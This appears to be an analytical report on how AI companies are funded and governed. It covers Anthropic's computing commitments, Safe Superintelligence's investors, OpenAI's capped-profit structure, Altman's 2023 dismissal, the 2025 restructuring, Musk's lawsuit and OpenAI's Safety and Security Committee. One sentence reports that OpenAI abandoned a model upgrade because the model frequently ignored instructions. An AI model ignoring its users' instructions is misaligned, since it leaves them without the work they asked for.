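| 2015 | Pledges to OpenAI | $1 billion |
| Nonprofit years | Donations OpenAI received | about $130 million |
| July 2017 | Sutskever's upper estimate for AGI hardware | $10 billion |
| 2021 | Anthropic's first investment round | $124 million |
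| November 2026 | Anthropic's share sales, including the underwriters' extra shares | nearly $120 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing | about $900 billion |
| Year from October 2026 | The part of those commitments that falls due | about $70.7 billion |

Anthropic's first funding round raised nearly as much as OpenAI's donors had given in total. Anthropic's bill for one year is now seven times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost.

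That bill puts more direct pressure on Anthropic than any shareholder's vote. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year, which is slightly less than the commitments falling due. Some of its financing also depends on continued growth. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached certain milestones, and it has bought half of them early. If Anthropic slowed down for safety, it could lose some of the remaining money and still owe for the capacity it had ordered.

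Anthropic could nevertheless afford to pause for a while. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, almost twice what it needed to pay that year's commitments. OpenAI is less able to afford a pause, with an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, including pay in shares. It has still abandoned an upgrade of its best model because the model frequently ignored instructions. Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, telling CNBC that he wanted to focus on the mission without the challenges of running a newly public company. These decisions suggest that the need for returns doesn't decide everything, though Altman's explanation implies that new shareholders would take some of his attention away from the mission.

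### Safe Superintelligence, a company without a product

Sutskever, who had set out the cost of hardware in 2017, later tried to raise money from investors without selling to customers. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he co-founded in June 2024, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It has said that it will release nothing until it has developed AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. SSI still raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and its total reached $8 billion after the chipmaker Nvidia invested $5 billion in 2026, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, which cites The Economist.

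This arrangement removes some commercial pressures. SSI has no subscribers or quarterly sales to protect, and it isn't competing on price with Anthropic and OpenAI. If its research revealed a danger, it could stop for six months without losing customers. It also reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy it.

But SSI has no income, so it depends on investors who expect a return. They invested at a valuation of about $32 billion, and they can recover their money only if SSI builds a superintelligence and sells access to it, SSI sells something less ambitious first, or someone buys their shares. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) says investors are reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said in late August that a first language model was days away. Much of the Globes article is rumour, and Singh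 was still quoting the "one product" line in October. If Baker was right about the plan, though, SSI's promise to wait lasted little more than two years.

SSI's need for computing power is also growing. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's money should let SSI increase its computing tenfold within 12 months. Sutskever argues that progress now depends more on new ideas than on scale, and if he is right, $8 billion may be enough for SSI to make substantial progress. Otherwise, SSI will soon have to compete for funding with companies that spend several times that amount in a year, and will have to show its investors results. *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest only after SSI gave it "rare access" to its secret research. The public has had no such access, so it can't tell whether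 SSI is keeping safety ahead of capability as it promises.

SSI has therefore mostly postponed commercial pressure, and it may face it at a worse time. Anthropic and OpenAI learn from millions of users how their weaker systems fail. If SSI keeps its word, its first product will be the most dangerous one it could make, and it will have to decide whether that product is safe after years without returns for its investors.

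## Nonprofit control and capped profit: OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI tried to settle the conflict between its investors and its mission in advance, whereas Safe Superintelligence has put off dealing with it. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it wrote into the contracts who would make decisions and how much an investor could earn.

OpenAI's founders relied on nonprofit control and capped profit. Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints and can remove a company's directors. Capped profit was OpenAI's rule, from 2019 to 2025, that an investor's returns stopped at a fixed multiple of the sum invested and the rest went to the nonprofit. A company could adopt either without the other, because limiting investors' returns doesn't determine who makes the company's decisions.

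At OpenAI, the charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and once an investor's returns reached the cap, the charity was entitled to everything above it. A company that only donates to charity gives the charity neither right. If a coffee chain gives 5% of its profit to a children's hospital, for example, the hospital can't dismiss the chain's manager. The owners keep the other 95% however large the profit grows, and they can probably stop giving next year.

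### The structure of 2019

OpenAI (2019) wrote that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise billions of dollars and still serve its mission, so it built a hybrid. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, describe it entity by entity:

1. The original charity, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top.
2. The charity owned all of a small company, OpenAI GP, whose job was to manage the business.
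3. OpenAI GP was the general partner of a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners share the profit. OpenAI's investors and employees were limited partners.
4. OpenAI LP was the majority owner of a further company, in which Microsoft came to hold a minority stake. OpenAI GP managed that company too.

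Limited partners were therefore entitled to a share of the profit but had no say in what the business did or who ran it. The charity controlled the business by owning the entity that managed it, so it did not need a majority stake. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the charity owned 50% or less of the lowest company in the structure.

In a large purple box at the start of the investors' paperwork, OpenAI warned that the partnership might never make a profit, and that the general partner had no obligation to make one and could spend all the cash on research. OpenAI later added that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. An investor who lost money because the board had held back a dangerous product would probably have had a weak claim in court. Putting the mission first also helped to protect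 the charity's tax exemption, as Aprill and colleagues explain, because an American charity that goes into business with investors has to show that the business serves its charitable purpose.

OpenAI also limited its directors' financial interests in the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. In March 2019, five of the eight directors were not employees, though the charitable foundation of one of the five, Reid Hoffman, was among the investors.

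OpenAI wrote all these rules when it had about 100 people, planned to make no commercial products and hoped to leave the question of how to pay investors until after it had built safe AGI. Less than four years later, it was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT.

### What Microsoft received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, sets out Microsoft's rights. Microsoft could vote only on matters that typically protect a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director of the nonprofit, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreement omitted that right.

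Microsoft's commercial rights were much stronger. It was the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing power and had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could also use the technology itself. The licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. This gave the board a power that could prove expensive for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. It is unclear how much of the exclusion survived the 2023 agreement. Elon Musk's lawyer said at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft's access now extended to AGI, while the CMA still listed AGI among the exclusions.

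### The cap in numbers

OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times their investment. In a 2019 example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The University of Michigan invested $20 million on similar terms, with a target of $2 billion. That target was a ceiling the university had no guarantee of reaching, although The Next Web calls it a hundred-to-one return.

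An investor whose percentage stayed the same would reach the hundredfold cap when OpenAI was worth 100 times as much as when they invested. Khosla Ventures, the first venture capital firm to invest, paid $50 million for 5%, according to Fortune (2026), which implies that OpenAI was then worth $1 billion. If Khosla kept its 5%, it would have reached its $5 billion cap when OpenAI was worth $100 billion.

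| Company value | Value of a 5% stake without a cap | Most that Khosla could receive | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | none |
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | none |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | none |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |

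The real threshold was higher, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage that early investors hold. If Khosla's 5% had shrunk to 2.5%, the cap would have taken effect at $200 billion.

Until returns reach the cap, a capped investor gains from every extra dollar of company value, just like an ordinary shareholder. The cap therefore gave investors no reason to accept slower growth or a delayed product until OpenAI had become one of the most successful investments in history. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) compared a hundredfold return with what early investors in a really successful startup earn.

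The cap could still make investors more cautious about extreme gambles. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between a safe plan that would make it worth $80 billion and a risky one with a 10% chance of making it worth $1 trillion and a 90% chance of leaving it worth nothing. Without a cap, a 5% stake is worth $4 billion under the safe plan and an average of $5 billion under the risky one. If the investor's return is capped at $5 billion, the risky plan is worth only $0.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers the safe one. This advantage depends on investors having some influence over the choice, and OpenAI had designed its structure to give them little.

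OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to give later investors lower multiples, and it did. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports on planning documents that show a target of $92 billion on Microsoft's investments of about $13 billion, an overall multiple of about seven. The potential payouts were still huge because the investments were so large. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before all investors had reached their targets.

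The $275 billion included a target for the nonprofit itself. OpenAI valued the technology the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million, and the target was a hundred times that, $6.08 billion, or about 2% of the total. Everything beyond $275 billion would also go to the nonprofit. It would receive about $231 billion, or 46%, if OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, and 73% if OpenAI paid out $1 trillion.

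Schizer objected that Microsoft's target was 15 times the nonprofit's, and questioned whether Microsoft's contribution had been that much more important. His comparison is fair for payouts of up to $275 billion, but it leaves out the much larger sums the nonprofit would get if payouts exceeded that amount. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that the return could also have been zero or negative. That risk is a good reason for Microsoft's high target, but it doesn't justify the nonprofit's low one. Schizer's main complaint was that the nonprofit had given up value without properly assessing what it got in return.

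The 2023 terms also provided for Microsoft's target to rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, which worked against the nonprofit. At that rate, the target would double in just under four years. If everyone's target rose as quickly, the $275 billion would become about $570 billion after four increases, and OpenAI could pay out $500 billion without the nonprofit receiving anything beyond its own target. The cap had become more like a debt with a high interest rate, and the nonprofit would get the excess only if OpenAI grew faster than the debt.

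OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. No investor had yet had to give up large returns above the caps, so nobody knows whether the caps would have stayed in place once they cost investors a lot of money.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Nonprofit control faced a test in November 2023, when the board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. The board could dismiss the chief executive and remove directors without asking investors or staff. But the three independent directors needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

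On Friday 17 November, the four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) stated publicly that the board had dismissed Altman mainly because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The statement gave no examples.

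Brockman resigned within hours, and three more people left by that evening, including research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had received no warning. By Saturday Nadella had lawyers preparing paperwork for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff, and late on Sunday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. About 95% of them eventually joined the threat, according to a count that Aprill and colleagues cite. On Tuesday morning, Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to move. Like Microsoft, the other investors had no vote to overrule the board, but they and the staff had a lot to lose. A sale of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion was reportedly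 in jeopardy.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley agreed to leave the board, and Sutskever also lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

### What the directors had against Altman

Toner wrote shortly afterwards that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Aprill and colleagues conclude that, if the public reports were accurate, the directors were doing what their fiduciary duty required. A charity's directors have to know whether its chief executive is pursuing its purpose, and they can't do that if he withholds information.

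The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. These findings are useful evidence, but OpenAI published only the summary, and the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

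The 2026 trial gave the public a much fuller account of the accusations against Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, according to RTÉ. He confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Toner said there was no single cause, and cited Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, said he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

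Altman denied all this. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not tried to deceive the board. Some of the witnesses against him had fallen out with him, but their complaints are hard to dismiss because several senior colleagues made similar ones.

The testimony also helps explain how the dismissal could concern safety even if no particular product had prompted it. McCauley said that when she joined the board she was "cautiously optimistic" about its structure, which she believed could resist pressure from investors, but that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. By late 2023 she doubted that the board could trust what Altman told it, and she expected the stakes for safety to rise a lot, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A director with such doubts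 can't say whether the next model is safe, which would be a serious problem even if every model so far had been harmless.

### Why the board's decision did not hold

Altman has said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a kind of governance failure, California Insider reports. The board never lost its formal control, and the outgoing directors lawfully dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their successors. But they lacked effective control, meaning the ability to make his dismissal last.

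One reason was that the employees owned part of the business. The company was worth a reported $80–90 billion, and Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not hoped to profit. Each of them had also agreed in writing that the mission came before their financial stake. That agreement could require them to accept a loss but not to stay at the company. Money probably does not explain everything. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Others may have liked Altman or disbelieved a board that had told them almost nothing.

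Microsoft's offer then gave the staff somewhere to go together. Without it, they would have had to find separate jobs or wait while Altman raised money for a new company, and some would probably have stayed. Luciano-Adams reports that Toner testified the offer made the threat to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to serve the mission.

Her reasoning is easier to follow given what would have happened if the directors had refused to give in. The charity would have kept full control of a company with few employees, while the same people kept building the same kind of models at Microsoft, whose directors owed their duty to shareholders and where no charity had a vote. The contracts gave the mission priority within OpenAI but did not bind people who left. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred Altman's return.

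OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power made this alternative realistic. Microsoft owned the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. It had given up computing power that its own AI teams wanted, and Nadella testified that it had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. This explains why he wanted to keep the staff together. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and the published evidence does not show that Microsoft threatened to withhold computing power, though such a threat may have been unnecessary.

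The CMA investigated whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. It distinguished material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, from de facto control, the ability to determine it. Microsoft conceded that it had had material influence since 2019. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence but not control. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers, so its conclusion is weaker evidence about whether Microsoft had control in November 2023, when it was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing.

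Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. He mostly suggested business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors had less experience in safety than their predecessors. The charity's board could still dismiss Altman, but he and Microsoft had both had a say in who joined it.

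### Whether the directors simply handled it badly

Many people conclude instead that the structure was sound but the directors used it badly. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers about the decision, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning key partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

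This view has considerable merit. The directors had a memo and a year's worth of evidence, but they gave the public one vague sentence. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees about an "evil coup", and the board had given staff very little information to judge that claim. A better-prepared board might have shown its evidence to senior staff, secured a successor they would follow, and called Nadella before he read the news. If half the employees had then stayed, Microsoft's offer would have been much less of a threat.

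But some of the bad process came from the structure. The directors were part-time and depended on the chief executive for information, so they could not easily run a full inquiry without alerting him. They also had reason not to warn Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake and worked closely with Altman. Even a good explanation would have had to persuade employees who stood to lose money by accepting it.

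If the directors of an ordinary company mishandle a dismissal and staff threaten to leave, the directors can usually turn to the shareholders for support, because the shareholders elected them and want the company to survive. OpenAI's investors did not elect its board, and the 2023 agreement had dropped Microsoft's unused right to appoint one director. When OpenAI's staff rebelled, nobody who could provide money or computing power supported the directors.

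## Who can enforce a charitable mission: OpenAI since 2024

One outsider, the state attorney general, had a legal duty to protect the purpose of OpenAI's charity. When OpenAI decided in 2024 to take its business out of the charity's control, it had to deal with the attorneys general of both Delaware and California.

### How charity law protects a purpose

People who give property to a charity give it up for good, and whoever holds it afterwards has to use it for the purpose of the gift. If a widow leaves her house to a charity as a home for orphans, the charity's directors can't turn it into a hotel and share the profits. They may be able to sell it at a fair price, but they then have to spend the money on orphans. Lawyers call property held on such terms a charitable trust. Courts apply much the same idea to the assets of charities that are legally corporations, such as OpenAI's nonprofit.

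Someone has to be able to sue if a charity's directors depart from its mission. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to go to court, so American states give the job to their attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its charity, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that operate or hold assets in California, and that power is the legal basis for the office's memorandum with OpenAI.

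Donors can rarely sue to enforce a charity's mission, because the gift is no longer theirs. The main exceptions are donors who attached enforceable conditions to their gifts, and relators, private people whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied to become relators. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned them down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a notice to the federal court that was hearing Musk's lawsuit.

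Enforcement therefore depends on officials who have many other duties. Bonta represents Californians, whose interests are not quite the same as humanity's. His memorandum begins with OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its economic impact of over $1 billion a year in the state, and OpenAI's first undertaking is to keep its headquarters there. California can reasonably want this, but it does nothing for the mission, and a state that wants to keep an employer may hesitate to sue it.

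### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 agreements

OpenAI needed to restructure to keep its latest investment from turning into debt. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the restructuring came out. OpenAI published its plan that December. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes the plan's main sentence, which said that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

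The nonprofit would have become a rich grant-maker with a minority stake in the business and no control over it. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over the business, because they supervise charities and can oversee a company mainly through the charity that controls it.

Opponents included Musk, who had sued in August 2024, and a coalition that petitioned Bonta to intervene. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan, so the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. OpenAI would still remove the caps on investors' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

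OpenAI did not concede that the law required any of this. Ten days later, it told Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", and that many of the petition's legal arguments failed when the facts were fairly stated. No court has decided who was right. But investors would probably have been reluctant to fund a restructuring that two attorneys general might ask a court to undo, so Jennings and Bonta had a lot of influence without suing.

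The negotiations took another five months. Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. OpenAI's memorandum with California is dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she did not object. OpenAI then completed the restructuring, after making about 20 commitments in what are now called the restructuring agreements.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
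|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The charity manages it through a company it owns | The nonprofit is a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints every director |
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; otherwise directors balance |
| Attorneys general | Can reach the business through the charity | Have almost no say over the business | Can act through the charity and enforce the agreements |
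| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote, although they may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to be in favour. Removing directors against the Foundation's wishes is therefore difficult for now, but it will become easier as OpenAI issues new shares and the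 Foundation's percentage falls.

The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Suppose a two-month delay would make a new model safer but cost $3 billion in sales. OpenAI's directors would not be allowed to weigh the lost sales against the danger, as directors of another public benefit corporation could. The rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions that could affect safety, such as whether to lobby against a safety law.

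The agreements also preserve the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI handles safety in developing and releasing models. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's powers come from a board resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company. Neither is public, so outsiders don't know exactly what the committee has to approve.

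OpenAI made several undertakings that are easier to check:

- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company would publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission.
- The company would give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs without charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
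- Senior managers would be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee every six months.

These promises give the attorneys general something more definite to enforce than a duty to humanity. A missing report, for example, is much easier to prove in court than a board's neglect of its mission. Under the California memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Members of the public gain no right to sue.

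A less obvious weakness is that the main safeguard against directors who care too little about the mission depends partly on those directors. Most of the nonprofit's rights last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. The nonprofit would have to warn Bonta 21 days before consenting to a change of control, and he could go to court.

### What the Foundation gained and lost

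The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, in exchange for giving up its right to everything above the caps. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%.

The table compares the new stake with the 2023 terms, which gave the nonprofit about $6 billion of the first $275 billion paid out and everything after that.

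| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share on the 2023 terms | Share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | at most $6 billion | $52 billion |
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The new arrangement is therefore better for the Foundation if OpenAI pays out less than about $363 billion, and worse if it pays out more. The actual break-even point was probably higher, because investors who came in after 2023 also had claims and Microsoft's target was rising every year. If the $275 billion had grown to $570 billion, the break-even point would be about $750 billion. The Foundation gave up a claim that would pay off only if OpenAI did extremely well, and received one that pays in nearly every case. Most charities would welcome that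 exchange, but the founders had designed the cap for the extreme case in which one company captures a large part of the world's income.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This could make up for some of the loss, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. OpenAI's critics at Not For Private Gain worry that the deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, so a pause of a few months would matter only if the price were close to the target near the end. The Foundation's wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, which is a more immediate problem. If the committee halted a release and the company lost 5% of its value, a stake of $200 billion would shrink by $10 billion.

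The nonprofit also lost a power over AGI. Microsoft's old licence excluded AGI, which might have let the nonprofit keep it off the market. The Foundation can still block an unsafe AGI through the committee, but it no longer has a separate right to decide what happens to a safe one. Under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until AGI is verified or until 2030, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

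Published values of the Foundation's stake differ mainly because OpenAI's valuation has changed. The original $130 billion was 26% of $500 billion. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A 26% stake would then have been worth $222 billion, but the Foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares. If new shareholders had acquired a tenth of the company, the Foundation would own 23.4%, worth $199 billion, which is consistent with the "close to $200 billion" in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment. Another published figure, about $167 billion, is 26% of $642 billion or just under 20% of $852 billion, so it may reflect an earlier valuation or a count that includes more shares.

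The Foundation can't spend most of this money yet. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of a $200 billion stake. Not For Private Gain compares this with the 5% a year that American law requires private foundations to spend, and finds the pace odd for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon. The comparison is a little harsh, since shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only that month. But at $1 billion a year, OpenAI would take 25 years to meet the $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience it announced with the restructuring.

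### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI was allowed to become a business. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had breached it and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman removed.

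OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions and that the company had needed the restructuring to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business, which had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. This is a strong argument if the charity's purpose is to have money to give away, but a weaker one if its purpose is to make AGI safe, because the charity may have become rich by helping to create the race it was founded to prevent.

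On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to choose between these views. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the deadlines varied by claim, and for the first claim he could not sue over harm from before August 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary more than two years before that date.

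The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to make the final decision. She adopted the verdict two days later, having said in court that substantial evidence supported it. The verdict form required jurors to skip the remaining questions if they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. They also did not consider the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

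Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. The day after the verdict, he asked the judge to make the decision on these claims final so that he could appeal before the rest of the case ended. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis written some time after 10 August, reports that she had not done so and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. At that point, his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were continuing, and the whole dispute was in mediation. The appeal widely reported that summer was in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

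OpenAI won, but the verdict doesn't show that the conversion was lawful. Musk sued too late, but that wouldn't necessarily stop an attorney general from suing, because California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved his other rights.

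### The Safety and Security Committee's first year

The best public evidence about the committee is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He also said nobody had pushed back, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

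This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it is sent. However, Kolter didn't say which models it delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish a test does OpenAI little harm, and managers may not have resisted either because they respect the committee or because it has not yet asked for anything that would hurt the business much. Stopping a finished model when a competitor was about to release a similar one would be a much harder test of the committee's power.

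The overlap between the two boards makes such a confrontation less likely. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who didn't. OpenAI then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work there, to only the Foundation's board, several weeks before the deadline in the restructuring agreements.

OpenAI Report Card, a critical website, says that OpenAI did the bare minimum and that Christiano's appointment looks like public relations after a summer of bad news. The timing does look convenient, but Not For Private Gain had asked for a second director with expertise in overseeing safety, and Christiano clearly has it. He and Kolter could raise an alarm together, though they could not outvote the other nine directors.

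Those nine have a difficult job even if they are sincere. They must usually balance profit and mission as directors of the company, and they must supervise the company, and therefore themselves, as directors of the Foundation. OpenAI agreed to train them every year to keep these duties separate. Training can clear up confusion about the duties, but it won't do much for a director who has a reason to prefer the company's interests.

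Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, according to OpenAI Report Card. These ties don't prove that anyone has made a bad decision. Under the agreements, most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies.

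It is also unclear whether the committee has any staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had employees to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This division of work may be sensible, since safety researchers need to be close to the models. But the committee exists to check the company's safety work, and part-time directors without their own staff have to rely largely on what the company tells them, a problem OpenAI's previous board also had with Altman in 2023.

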